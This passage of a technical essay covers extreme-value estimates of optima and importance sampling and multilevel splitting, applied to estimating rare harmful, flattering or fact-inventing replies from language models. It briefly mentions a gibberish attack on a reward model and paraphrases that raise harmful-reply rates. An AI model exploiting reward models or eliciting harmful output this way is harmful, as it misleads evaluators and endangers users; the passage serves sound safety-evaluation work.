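One can fit all three parameters by maximum likelihood. A much simpler estimate of a uses only the lowest result z₁, the second lowest z₂ and the highest zₙ. It takes the value of a for which the distances of these three results from a form a geometric progression, (z₁ − a)(zₙ − a) = (z₂ − a)². The solution is

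â = z₁ − (z₂ − z₁)² / (z₁ + zₙ − 2z₂)

*Interval estimation of a global optimum for large combinatorial problems* (Golden and Alt, 1979) added a confidence interval. Under the Weibull model, a single result exceeds a + b with probability 1/e, so all n results exceed it with probability e^(−n). The optimum therefore lies between z₁ − b and z₁ with probability 1 − e^(−n). About 63% of results should fall below a + b, so b can be estimated by subtracting â from the result at that rank.

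Suppose ten runs find tours of 1,012, 1,018, 1,025, 1,031, 1,036, 1,040, 1,047, 1,055, 1,066 and 1,082 kilometres.

1. The two best results differ by 6, and z₁ + zₙ − 2z₂ is 58. The estimated optimum is 1,012 − 36/58, or about 1,011.4.
2. The seventh result is 1,047, so the estimate of b is 1,047 − 1,011.4 = 35.6.
3. The interval runs from 976.4 to 1,012, with a nominal confidence of 1 − e^(−10), or 99.995%.

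A more cautious version subtracts the estimate of b from â instead of z₁, which moves the lower end to 975.8.

The nominal confidence assumes b is known, but ten results give only a rough estimate of it. It also depends entirely on the model. If the true optimum were 950 and the heuristic could not get below 1,010 from any start, the ten results could look the same, and the interval would miss the optimum because, as with the stalled hill-climber, it would reflect only where the runs stopped.

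### De Haan's estimate from random points

In 1981 Laurens de Haan proposed an estimator that needs no heuristic. *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics* (de Carvalho, 2011) explains the method and tests it on functions with known minima.

The method evaluates a function at n random points and uses only the two lowest values, L₁ and L₂. Two are enough because theory supplies the shape of the tail. Near a smooth minimum in k dimensions, a function is usually approximately quadratic, so the points whose values lie within t of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with a radius proportional to √t and a volume proportional to t^(k/2). The share of random points that land there is also proportional to t^(k/2), so c = k/2 and ξ = −2/k. *On the Theoretical Capacity of Evolution Strategies* (2016) derives the same shape for the best of a large random population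 near a quadratic optimum.

Write l for the true minimum. For large n, the ratio (L₁ − l)/(L₂ − l), raised to the power k/2, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An interval that misses the minimum with probability p therefore runs from

L₁ − (L₂ − L₁) / ((1 − p)^(−2/k) − 1)

up to L₁. In two dimensions, a 95% interval extends 19 times the gap between the two lowest values below L₁, and a 99% interval extends 99 times the gap. In 100 dimensions, the 95% interval extends about 970 times the gap.

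De Carvalho tried the method on six two-dimensional functions, with 1,000 trials at each sample size. For the Beale function, whose minimum is 0, the average 95% interval ran from −0.092 to 0.005 with 10,000 points and from −0.0018 to 0.0001 with 500,000.

The Easom function was harder. It is almost flat across a square 200 units wide, except for one narrow well that reaches −1. The average 95% interval was −4.5 to −0.3 with 10,000 points and widened to −5.4 to −0.5 with 20,000. It did not narrow until 500,000 points, when it was −1.65 to −0.96.

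These are average interval ends, and de Carvalho does not report how often the intervals contained the minimum. For the Easom function, the 95% interval must miss the true minimum of −1 at least about 17% of the time, instead of 5%. In about 17% of samples of 10,000 points, no point falls within 1.5 units of the bottom of the well. The lowest value is then above −0.026, so the interval can't reach below about −0.5. It fails because the quadratic shape holds only inside the well and too few points land there, not because anything is wrong with the sampling.

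When the search space has many dimensions, random points rarely fall near the optimum. Heuristics get much closer, but theory no longer gives the shape of the distribution of their results.

### How the estimates performed

Derigs (1985), in *Using Confidence Limits for the Global Optimum in Combinatorial Optimization*, extensively tested point and interval estimates of the optimum on two hard problems. On published travelling-salesman problems, the point estimates were good and the intervals always contained the true optimum. The results were somewhat less satisfactory on quadratic assignment problems, which place facilities at locations to minimize the cost of traffic between them. On these problems, simple formulas did about as well as maximum likelihood. Derigs still concluded that statistical bounds are "highly useful" for quadratic assignment. The likely reason is that guaranteed lower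 bounds are weak for those problems, so even a rough statistical bound adds something.

Intervals with a nominal confidence near 100% should contain the optimum every time, so full coverage on the travelling-salesman problems agrees with the theory. But intervals that are much too wide would also achieve full coverage.

Carling and Meng (2015), in *Confidence in heuristic solutions?*, tested statistical bounds on 40 p-median problems with known optima. A p-median problem involves choosing p sites to minimize the total distance customers travel. The paper found the bounds reliable, provided that the heuristic's solutions were already close to the optimum. That condition is easy to check when the optimum is known, but on a new problem the distance to the optimum is what the user wants to estimate.

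In *Teoría del valor extremo como criterio de parada en la optimización heurística*, Yepes, Carbonell and González-Vidosa (2010) minimized the cost of a reinforced-concrete vault with 45 design variables and an unknown optimum. Each of 3,000 runs started from a random design and moved to the cheapest neighbouring design until no neighbour was cheaper. The cheapest result cost €5,182 per metre. A Weibull fit put the optimum at €5,140, less than 1% lower, and they accepted the cheapest design as good enough.

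The fit passed two standard goodness-of-fit tests, and a further test found no sign of dependence between runs, but the fitted curve can't be right over the whole range. With its shape of 2.49 and scale of €809, the chance that a run ends as high as €10,502, the most expensive result, is about e^(−110). The fit is much better at the cheap end, where the fitted 5% point is about €5,385, against €5,399 in the data. The cheap end matters more for estimating the optimum, so this mismatch may do little harm.

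Small samples gave erratic estimates. Yepes and colleagues drew nine samples at each of several sizes from the 3,000 results. With 10 runs per sample, the estimated optimum ranged from €4,969 to €5,543. With 1,000 runs, it still ranged from €5,140 to €5,230. The highest of these estimates was €48 above a cost the search had reached, so it could not be the lowest possible cost.

### Is a local optimum the best of many random draws?

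A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves. Yepes and colleagues openly state that one must accept the usual assumption that a local optimum is the extreme of a simple random sample of the solutions the search visited on the way.

A hill-climber's successive solutions resemble each other, and the number of them depends on how the run goes, so its final result is not literally the best of m independent samples. Best-of-m sampling preserves the tail index ξ because the samples are independent and m is fixed in advance.

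The fitted shape of the vault costs supports the same conclusion. If cost varied smoothly around the optimum in all 45 variables, both random designs and the best of m random designs would give c = 22.5 and ξ = −0.04. The local optima gave c = 2.49 and ξ = −0.40. The comparison is only indicative, because the real variables change in steps and building rules restrict them.

Masuyama, Dan and Umetani (2022), in *Curse of Scale-Freeness*, defend a weaker assumption. If every run starts afresh in the same random way, the results of different runs are independent and identically distributed, whatever happens within a run. The limit theorem then applies to the best of n runs, even if a single run does not resemble the best of m random draws.

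This defence works, but the endpoint is now that of the distribution of the heuristic's results. Masuyama and colleagues note that it equals the true optimum if the set of solutions is finite and the heuristic can reach the optimum from a suitable start. Otherwise it may differ. They also report that Velasco, Guerrero and Hospitaler (2022), in *Can the global optimum of a combinatorial optimization problem be reliably estimated*, raise concerns about the reliability of the whole approach.

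A good heuristic often finds the same solution many times, but a Weibull distribution is continuous, so ties have zero probability. *Statistical Inference with Large Combinatorial Problems* (1981) deletes repetitions before fitting the distribution. It also proposes dividing the local optima into groups and fitting the distribution to the best of each group. Each of these values is the best of several independent draws, although the draws come from the distribution of local optima.

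Deleting repeated results discards evidence. When independent starts keep ending at the same best value, that value is more likely to be the best the heuristic can reach, which is why Bayesian stopping rules for multi-start search use the repeat counts. The simple three-result formula treats ties in an extreme way, giving the tied value as the optimum whenever the two best results are equal.

A recent case from particle physics shows the conflict between repetitions and fitted endpoints. In *A thrust to trust minimum thrust*, Cacciari (2025) looked for the arrangement of N particle momenta that minimizes thrust, a measure of how strongly the particles line up along one axis, or equivalently maximizes τ = 1 − thrust. Cacciari ran differential evolution (DE) and CMA-ES hundreds of times each. With five particles, all 100 DE runs agreed with an exact solution. With more particles, the results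 varied, and Cacciari fitted a Weibull distribution to them.

| Particles | Optimizer | Highest τ found | Runs that found it | Fitted maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | DE | 0.483429 | 12 of 500 | 0.48361 ± 0.00007 |
| 10 | DE | 0.485275 | 5 of 500 | 0.48536 ± 0.00005 |
| 10 | CMA-ES | 0.485275 | 3 of 500 | 0.485286 ± 0.000007 |
| 13 | CMA-ES | 0.489876 | 1 of 500 | 0.48984 ± 0.00008 |
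| 14 | CMA-ES | 0.490899 | 1 of 500 | 0.49088 ± 0.00005 |

With nine particles, 12 runs of DE and 11 of CMA-ES reached the same value, which suggests it is the true maximum. The maximum estimated from the DE results is still more than two standard errors higher. With 13 and 14 particles, the fitted maximum is lower than a value already found, which is impossible for a true maximum, though the difference is within one standard error. A second, Bayesian analysis prevents this by allowing only endpoints at or above the best value found. Cacciari acknowledges that a few deep optima may attract many runs and distort the distribution, but ignores this for simplicity.

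A combinatorial problem has finitely many solutions, so its values are discrete. *Heavy tails in the distribution of time-to-solution for classical and quantum annealing* (2015) points out that a distribution with finitely many values does not satisfy the condition behind the limit theorem. Its highest value has a positive probability, so the maximum of enough draws equals that value and no limiting curve appears.

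Yepes and colleagues reply that with about 10^44 possible designs, a continuous curve is close enough. That is fair as long as the gaps between neighbouring values are small compared with the spread of the results. It is less convincing when the objective is a worst case, such as the lateness of the latest job in a schedule, because many schedules can share exactly the same value.

The estimated range for the true maximum seems to depend on the heuristic, most clearly in the results for ten particles. Both optimizers found the same highest value, but in Cacciari's Bayesian analysis, the 68% interval for the true maximum from the DE results starts at 0.485307, above the 95% upper bound of 0.485304 from the CMA-ES results. The true maximum is the same for both, so the difference must come from the optimizers or from chance. Hüsler, Cruz and colleagues (2003) made a related comparison in *On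 Optimization and Extreme Value Theory*, fitting Weibull distributions to the outcomes of random search and two evolution strategies.

*Statistical Inference with Large Combinatorial Problems* proposes pooling the local optima from several heuristics into one sample, and argues that heuristics "of intermediate power" suit the method best. This makes sense because a weak heuristic stops far from the optimum and requires a long extrapolation, while a very strong one repeatedly returns the same few solutions. In *A unified approach to statistical quality assessment in heuristic combinatorial optimization*, Giddings found many such proposals but no common framework for comparing them, and built a probability model of randomized heuristics to provide one.

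### Why more runs help less and less

If the fitted optimum is unreliable, the obvious alternative is to keep running the heuristic. Masuyama and colleagues calculate how much that helps. Let r(ε) be the probability that a run ends within a relative gap ε of the best value the heuristic can reach, and suppose that r(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^ψ for small ε. The best of n runs will be near the level that one run in n reaches. Setting r(ε) = 1/n gives a gap proportional to n^(−1/ψ), or

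expected gap ≈ constant × n^ξ, with ξ = −1/ψ

The exact result replaces the constant with a factor that varies more slowly than any power of n.

Halving the gap requires 2^(−1/ξ) times as many runs in total, or 32 times as many when ξ = −0.2. After 1,000 runs, the user needs 31,000 more to halve the gap and another 992,000 to halve it again. The number of extra runs needed for each halving is proportional to the number already done. Masuyama and colleagues call this the curse of scale-freeness.

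Improvement is even slower if r(ε) falls like exp(−1/ε), in which case ξ = 0 and the gap shrinks only like 1/log n. A tail index of zero can therefore occur with a finite maximum, as well as with a heavy tail.

Masuyama and colleagues tested the prediction on 100 random travelling-salesman problems with 1,000 cities each, and computed the exact optimum for each problem. They combined three ways of building a starting tour with two local search methods, and ran each of the six combinations a million times per problem. On logarithmic scales, the gap to the optimum fell roughly in a straight line as the number of runs grew, which is consistent with a power law.

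They then took five standard problems with 11,849 to 18,512 cities and added iterated local search, which randomly changes the best tour so far instead of starting afresh. After a million iterations, the independent restarts were still more than 1% above the optimum, while iterated local search was always within 0.5% and sometimes within 0.1%. Neither method reached the optimum. After a slow start and a rapid middle phase, even iterated local search improved at best at a power-law rate. Its runs build on each other, so the theorem does not cover it and this evidence is purely experimental.

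A negative ξ close to zero also makes the endpoint hard to estimate. In a peaks-over-threshold fit, the endpoint lies σ/|ξ| above the threshold. With σ = 1, ξ = −0.2 and 300 exceedances, the 95% interval for ξ is about −0.29 to −0.11. If we hold σ fixed, this puts the endpoint between 3.4 and 9.1 above the threshold. Extrapolation is therefore least precise when ξ is near zero, which is also when further search progresses most slowly.

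### An endpoint survives search better than a tail index

The optimum doesn't depend on how often a search visits each solution, so any search that can get arbitrarily close to the optimum has the same endpoint as random draws, though its tail index can differ.

Suppose scores have a maximum of 1, and a random draw comes within t of it with probability t², so the tail index ξ is −0.5. A search that favours each score in inverse proportion to its distance from the maximum comes within t with probability t, so its index is −1. Both distributions end at 1, so an operations researcher estimating the maximum can ignore the change in the index. But an evaluator who needs the index for random draws would get −1 instead of −0.5.

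The Weibull model also assumes a finite endpoint, so every fit implies a light tail, even though an evaluator of tails is trying to find out how heavy the tail is. For example, if scores drawn from a power law have a highest value of 200, a second highest of 140 and a lowest of 20, the three-result formula, applied to maxima, gives an estimated maximum of 260, although the distribution has no maximum. The assumption is harmless for tour lengths, because no tour can be shorter than zero. For reward scores, an evaluator would have to fit a model that allows ξ to have any sign, and would still be estimating the tail index of the search distribution.

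Independent restarts and the comparison of two optimizers are both worth copying. If the two optimizers give clearly different estimates, as they did for ten particles, at least one estimate doesn't describe the scoring function itself. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates do describe it, because both optimizers may stall in the same places.

An estimate of the maximum reward would be useful in its own right, because no policy can have an average reward above it. But the estimate depends on how well the search finds high rewards. One version of the gibberish attack on the Skywork reward model scored about 10 points higher on average than the other, so a maximum fitted to the weaker version's results could easily have been lower than scores the stronger version reached.

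## Correcting for search with sampling weights

An evaluator needs to know how likely the search was to draw each item to estimate a tail index, although an operations researcher can estimate a maximum without this information. If the search records these probabilities, the evaluator can use them to correct for it. Researchers in rare-event simulation, who estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests, have made this correction for decades.

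### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a distribution that produces high scores more often than the base distribution does, then weights the draws to cancel the difference. To estimate P(S > v):

1. Choose a sampling distribution q that can produce every output that scores above v and has a positive probability p under the base distribution.
2. Draw n outputs independently from q and score them.
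3. Give each output x the importance weight w = p(x)/q(x).
4. Add up the weights of the outputs that score above v, and divide by n.

An output that q produces ten times too often counts for a tenth, so the estimate is right on average whatever q is.

Sampling weights can greatly reduce the number of draws needed to estimate a tail probability. Exponential tilting with λ = 0.9 makes 14% of draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 exceed 20, instead of about 2 in a billion. Each score s then gets the weight 10·e^(−0.9s). With 10,000 tilted draws, the standard error of the estimated probability of exceeding 20 is about 6% of the true value. Sampling from the original distribution would need about 130 billion draws to be as precise.

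The ideal q draws only outputs that score above v, in proportion to their base probabilities. Every weight would then equal P(S > v), so one draw would give the exact answer. Constructing this q requires already knowing P(S > v), so in practice q is an approximation.

A good distribution for estimating a failure probability differs from a good strategy for finding one failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents that drove a simulated car or balanced a simulated humanoid body. Chance affected each run, so every starting condition x had some failure probability f(x). The fastest way to find a failure is to run the agent repeatedly from the start with the highest f. The sampling distribution that gives the estimate the smallest variance is proportional to p(x)·√f(x), which covers every start from which the agent can fail.

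Since f was unknown, Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict it, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. With these predictions, they found a humanoid failure after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. A poor prediction adds noise but no bias to the estimated failure rate, as long as the predicted probabilities are bounded away from zero.

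### A weighted Hill estimator

The same weights correct a tail index. For the scores sᵢ above a threshold u, the weighted Hill estimator is

H = Σ wᵢ·log(sᵢ/u) / Σ wᵢ

With equal weights, this is Hill's ordinary formula. The denominator, divided by n, estimates P(S > u). The ratio of numerator to denominator estimates the average log-ratio among base draws above u, which is ξ for an exact power law. Any constant factor in the weights cancels in this ratio, so the evaluator needs to know the weights only up to that factor. The evaluator can also use the weights in a peaks-over-threshold fit, by multiplying each score's term in the log-likelihood by its weight. Survey statisticians make the same kind of correction when they deliberately interview some groups more often than others.

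The search that oversampled a power law with exponent 4 by a factor of s² produces scores with an exponent of 2, so the ordinary Hill estimate is 0.5. Weights of s^(−2) correct the estimate to the true value of 0.25. With 300 exceedances, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.012, slightly lower than the 0.014 from 300 random exceedances, because the search finds more of the very high scores.

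Weighting removes only the bias that comes from search. The Hill estimate still depends on the arbitrary zero and the choice of threshold.

### When a few weights dominate

If one weight is much larger than the rest, the estimate depends almost entirely on one draw. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. It is only a rough guide to precision because it ignores the scores that the weights multiply. In the s² example, it is about 225 for 300 exceedances, which suggests a loss of precision, although precision improved.

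Uneven weights are hard to avoid in long texts because each token multiplies the weight by another ratio. Suppose the logarithm of that ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 tokens, the log-weights have a standard deviation of 1, and the effective sample size is about 37% of n. If the standard deviation per token is 0.3, the effective sample size falls to about n/8,000. A sampling model must therefore stay close to the base model at almost every token.

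Undersampling causes a problem that is harder to notice. In the earlier example, where the search undersamples by s^(−4) and the searched scores have an exponent of 8, the correcting weights grow like s⁴. They therefore follow a power law with exponent 2 and have infinite variance. A typical sample contains none of the very large weights that make the variance infinite, so its effective sample size can look acceptable.

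Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, a method from Bayesian statistics, tests for this problem by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights. The fitted shape, k, is the tail index of the weights. Their variance is finite when k is below 0.5, and users commonly accept values up to about 0.7. The method also replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, which reduces the noise but adds a little bias. In the s^(−4) example, k is 0.5. More generally, k is d/(α + d) for a power law with exponent α and undersampling by s^(−d). When α = 4, k passes 0.7 at d ≈ 9.3.

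The k diagnostic is a tail estimate from a finite sample, so it has the same weaknesses as other such estimates. It extrapolates from the weights in the sample and can't detect a group of outputs that is missing from the sample.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches rare scores without importance weights, by breaking one tiny probability into a product of moderate ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the adaptive version:

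1. Draw N items from the base distribution and score them.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of the scores exceed, such as 40%, and record the share.
3. Discard the items below the level, and copy survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Change each item by many small random steps. Reject any step that takes the score below the level, and accept or reject the others by a rule that preserves the base distribution above the level.
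5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches v, then multiply the recorded shares.

If each level keeps 40% of the items, 23 levels reach a probability of 1 in a billion. With 2,000 independent items at each level, the standard error would be about 13% of the estimated probability. Random sampling would need nearly 60 billion draws to match that. But the small steps also require many evaluations, about 41 million in total if each item takes 900 steps per level, the setting that Parulekar and Liu used.

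The levels also trace the tail function. For a power law with exponent 2, each level is about 1.6 times the one before. The levels are equally spaced for an exponential tail and get closer together for a Gaussian tail. An evaluator could therefore judge the shape of the tail much further out than random draws reach.

A weakness of splitting is that the first few levels may eliminate every item from a region whose scores become high only later. If the small steps can't cross the low-scoring items in between, later samples will never include that region.

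### Why hill-climbing supplies no usable weights

A hill-climber also keeps high scorers and changes them a little at a time, but it records nothing that an evaluator could turn into weights. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any method of finding bad cases can become an importance sampler if one can compute the ratios p(x)/q(x). For a hill-climber, q(x) is the total probability of all combinations of starting point and random choices that end at x, so computing it would mean tracing every such path.

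Even an exact q(x) would not fully correct for the search, because a climber that stops only at local optima has q = 0 for every other text, which breaks the requirement in step 1 of importance sampling. The weighted endpoints would estimate the probability that the base model generates a high-scoring local optimum, which can be a tiny fraction of the probability that it generates a high-scoring text.

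The practical answer is to build the search around a known distribution from the start. Wu and Hilton took an existing gradient-guided optimizer and used its suggestions as proposals in a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which accepts or rejects each change so that in the long run it visits input x with probability proportional to

p(x)·e^(M(x)/T)

where M(x) is the score and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the search favours high scores. The weight is then e^(−M(x)/T) times a constant, which they estimated from the same samples. This is exponential tilting, so a heavy-tailed score with no upper limit would leave the algorithm with no distribution to converge to.

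### A region the sampler never visits

Even with correct weights, an estimate can be badly wrong while its standard error looks small. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simple case. The input X is standard normal, and the system fails if X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. The evaluator knows only about the failures at X ≥ γ and samples from a normal distribution centred on γ.

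Take γ = 4 and k = 0.75, so the system fails above 4 or below −3. The true failure probability has two parts:

- P(X ≥ 4) ≈ 3.2 in 100,000
- P(X ≤ −3) ≈ 135 in 100,000

Together they come to about 1.4 in 1,000. The evaluator draws 10,000 values from the normal distribution centred on 4 and gives each value x the weight e^(8−4x). Half the draws land above 4, and their weights give an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 3.0 to 3.3 in 100,000. The estimate is 44 times too low, though its apparent standard error is 2%.

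The estimator is nevertheless unbiased. About one draw in 780 billion from the sampling distribution falls below −3, and any such draw has a weight of at least 485 million. A single one in a run of 10,000 draws would make the estimated probability at least 48,500. Averaged over a huge number of runs, these absurd values make up the missing 135 in 100,000, but they almost never occur in practice.

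The general theorem shows that the true relative variance of the estimator grows exponentially with γ. It also shows that if the number of draws grows only polynomially, the estimate settles on P(X ≥ γ), and the relative variance that the evaluator computes from the draws also grows only polynomially. When k is above 1, the missed region is the less likely of the two and the estimate is nearly right. The estimate is far too low when the search has settled on the less likely region, as it has here.

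No diagnostic can repair this after the fact. If a run has no draws below −3, the weights, the effective sample size and the Pareto k would be the same whether the system fails only above 4 or also fails below −3, although the estimate is excellent in the first case and useless in the second.

Random draws are a partial safeguard, since about 14 in 10,000 would be failures, nearly all below −3. The evaluator could also draw 10% of the sample from the base distribution and compute the weights for the mixture, which limits every weight to 10. A run of 10,000 would then have a 74% chance of including at least one value below −3, and each such value would add 0.001 to the estimate. Neither precaution would help if both regions had probabilities near 1 in a billion.

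### Dominating points and an upper bound

To estimate the probability reliably, the sampler must cover every separate part of the failure region. For Gaussian inputs, the theory identifies a set of dominating points, each of which is the most likely failure in its part of the region. If λ is the mean and Σ the covariance, every failing input x must have some dominating point a with

(a − λ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0

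which puts x on the far side of a plane through a. The set must also contain no unnecessary points. In the example, the dominating points are 4 and −3. Half the draws should come from a normal distribution centred on each, and 10,000 of them would then give the true 1.4 in 1,000 with a standard error of about 3%.

Arief and colleagues prove that such a mixture is efficient, meaning that the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows only polynomially in log(1/P), where P is the failure probability. With random sampling, the number grows like 1/P.

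An evaluator testing a black box can't find all the dominating points, because that requires knowing the whole failure region. Arief and colleagues therefore settle for an upper bound on P. They assume orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input causes a failure, so does any input at least as extreme in every coordinate. Under this assumption, each safe test shows that a whole box of inputs is safe. If a car stays safe when two disturbances have sizes 2 and 3, it is also safe whenever the first is at most 2 and the second at most 3.

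Everything outside the cleared boxes counts as a possible failure. This enlarged region contains the true failure region, so its probability is an upper bound on the true failure probability. Its boundary is jagged and can have thousands of dominating points. A neural network smooths the boundary without treating any uncleared input as safe, and an optimizer then finds the dominating points of the smoother region.

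On a two-dimensional test with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as 10^(−24), the method always gave valid bounds. A common method, which fits a single Gaussian to the failures, found only one of the points. It underestimated the probability by about 50%, even though its estimated relative error was below 5% for most settings. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Fitting two Gaussians worked well, but an evaluator would have to know that two were enough.

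Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following a human driver whose acceleration depended on 15 random inputs. Ten thousand random tests produced no crash. Splitting and the single-Gaussian method gave stable estimates, but two other methods without guarantees gave higher ones, which suggests the stable estimates were too low. The smoothed region had 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the raw boxes.

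The guarantee assumes monotonicity, which is plausible for physical disturbances such as hard braking. This assumption has no obvious counterpart for text, because tokens have no order that makes one sequence more extreme than another in every position. The theory also requires light-tailed inputs, although these can still produce heavy-tailed scores, as when the score is the exponential of a Gaussian input. For heavy-tailed inputs, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) refers readers to other schemes, including mixtures that allow for single very large jumps.

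### Searching inputs or extrapolating activations

Wu and Hilton built a benchmark with known answers to test estimates of how often a given token is a language model's top prediction. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight distributions of random input text. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with about 65,000 model calls, too few for random sampling to work.

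Two of the methods searched over inputs and reweighted the results. One was the Metropolis–Hastings sampler, and the other chose each token independently, with probabilities adjusted by gradients. Two more methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations on random inputs. The simpler one fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then used the fit to estimate the chance of a gap of zero. The other split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, turning 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

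The input searches were the most accurate, followed by recombination. On a loss based on the ratio of the true to the estimated probability, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler scored 1.48 on the four-layer model and recombination scored 2.16. The Gaussian fit scored 2.48, barely better than the 2.62 from using the same estimate for every token. Its poor score is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating a fitted curve from ordinary draws to events thousands of times rarer.

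That ranking depended on an adjustment that an evaluator couldn't make in practice. The input searches often found no input that triggered the token, so they gave an estimate of exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore rescaled each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the rescaling, using a loss that stays finite at zero. They also corrected a bug in the recombination method and added multilevel splitting in activation space, where small steps are easier than in text because activations vary continuously. The items start as activations from real inputs, and the small steps follow a distribution fitted to such activations.

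Their loss has a setting that controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At one value, it penalizes errors by the same factor equally in either direction. At a stricter value, the penalty for underestimating by a factor of 10 is about 5 times the penalty for overestimating by a factor of 10, and for a factor of 1,000 it is about 170 times as large. Lower losses are better, and each cell gives the results for one, two and four layers.

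| Method | Loss with equal penalties | Loss when underestimates cost more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input search, independent tokens | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Input search, Metropolis–Hastings | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| Recombined activations | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| Splitting in activation space | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

Without rescaling, the input searches performed worst. Splitting did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, although its lead on the two-layer model was negligible. When underestimates were penalized more, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator who fears calling a dangerous tail safe might therefore prefer recombination, even though it is more biased. It is also much faster, taking about 1.3 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared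 with 408 for splitting.

The reference probabilities are noisy. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens that appeared least often, splitting no longer beat recombination on every model under equal penalties.

Some of the splitting estimates were more than 1,000 times too low, and the usual checks didn't reveal it. Repeated runs on the same token typically agreed to within about 25%, and the small steps appeared to explore each level well. The cause was probably the tail of the distribution fitted to the activations. Parulekar and Liu tested different tails on 12 tokens from the hardest input distribution, random hexadecimal text. With a Gaussian, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With Student-t distributions,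 the share fell to 50% for a tail exponent of 10, 8% for an exponent of 5 and zero for an exponent of 3.

This version needs a formula for the tail of the activations, although splitting needs none for the tail of the scores. The choice of formula can change the answer by a factor of a thousand. The sampler may also reach activations that no text can produce.

### Harm rates from fewer replies

The benchmark used tiny models and single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to whole replies from models with roughly 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. For a fixed query, it estimated the probability that an automated judge would rate the model's reply harmful.

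The first experiment sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. For 74% of the requests, at least one of its 10,000 random replies was harmful. The corresponding figures for Phi-4 were 1.0% and 27%. A single reply per request is therefore a poor measure of rare behaviour.

To find these replies with less computation, Angell and colleagues sampled from altered versions of each model that were more likely to produce harmful text. They weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They kept the altered models close to the originals so that these weights would not become too uneven, and made sure that the altered models could still produce any reply the originals could. They chose the version expected to give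 the least noisy estimates.

With 1,000 weighted replies per query, most estimates agreed with the brute-force results from 10,000. Across the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for estimating how often two models flattered users or invented facts, reducing the number of samples most where the behaviour was rarest.

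This agreement is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for probabilities high enough to measure by brute force. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 still has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 replies, and the comparison left out queries for which brute force found nothing harmful. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. Such an estimate could be much too low if the altered model tends to produce one kind of harmful reply and the original occasionally produces another, for the reason Arief and colleagues identified.

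Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For the request with the estimate of 5 in a trillion, the worst paraphrase had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000. They also sampled up to 200 replies to the worst paraphrases directly from the original models. Harmful replies appeared much more often than for the original wording, so the high estimates were not an artefact of the weights.

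They used the resulting 7,725 queries to forecast the worst case on unseen ones. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful reply is at most τ, the chance that the worst of n queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Measurements of F on a random 30% of the queries predicted the other 70% well. The test was fairly easy, because paraphrases of the same request usually fell on both sides of the split.

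This forecast uses the observed shares without fitting a tail, so it can't assign any chance to values above that of the worst query in the evaluation set. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds τ, the forecast chance is zero for any n. Yet the true share above τ could easily be 1 in 1,000, in which case the worst of the other 5,400 queries would almost certainly exceed τ. The line that Jones and colleagues fit to the highest values would give a forecast above zero, but only by assuming a shape for the tail. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using their own weighted estimates in place of the fixed harmful sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly used.

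## Missed regions in software fuzzing and robustness scoring

An importance sampler that misses a region can give an estimate that is far too low without its diagnostics showing a problem. Software testers face a similar problem when a long search finds no bug and they want to know how likely a bug still is. So do researchers who estimate how much disturbance an image classifier can withstand. In both fields, people have calculated numerical assurances from incomplete searches, and others have then tested those assurances.

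### What a fuzzer does

A fuzzer tests a program by running it on a huge number of generated inputs and watching for crashes and other faults. Many fuzzers start from a valid file and mutate it by flipping bits, deleting bytes or inserting random ones. A blackbox fuzzer uses no information about what happens inside the program, while a greybox fuzzer records which parts of the code each input runs. When an input reaches new code, the greybox fuzzer saves it and mutates it further, since the mutated versions may get deeper into the program.

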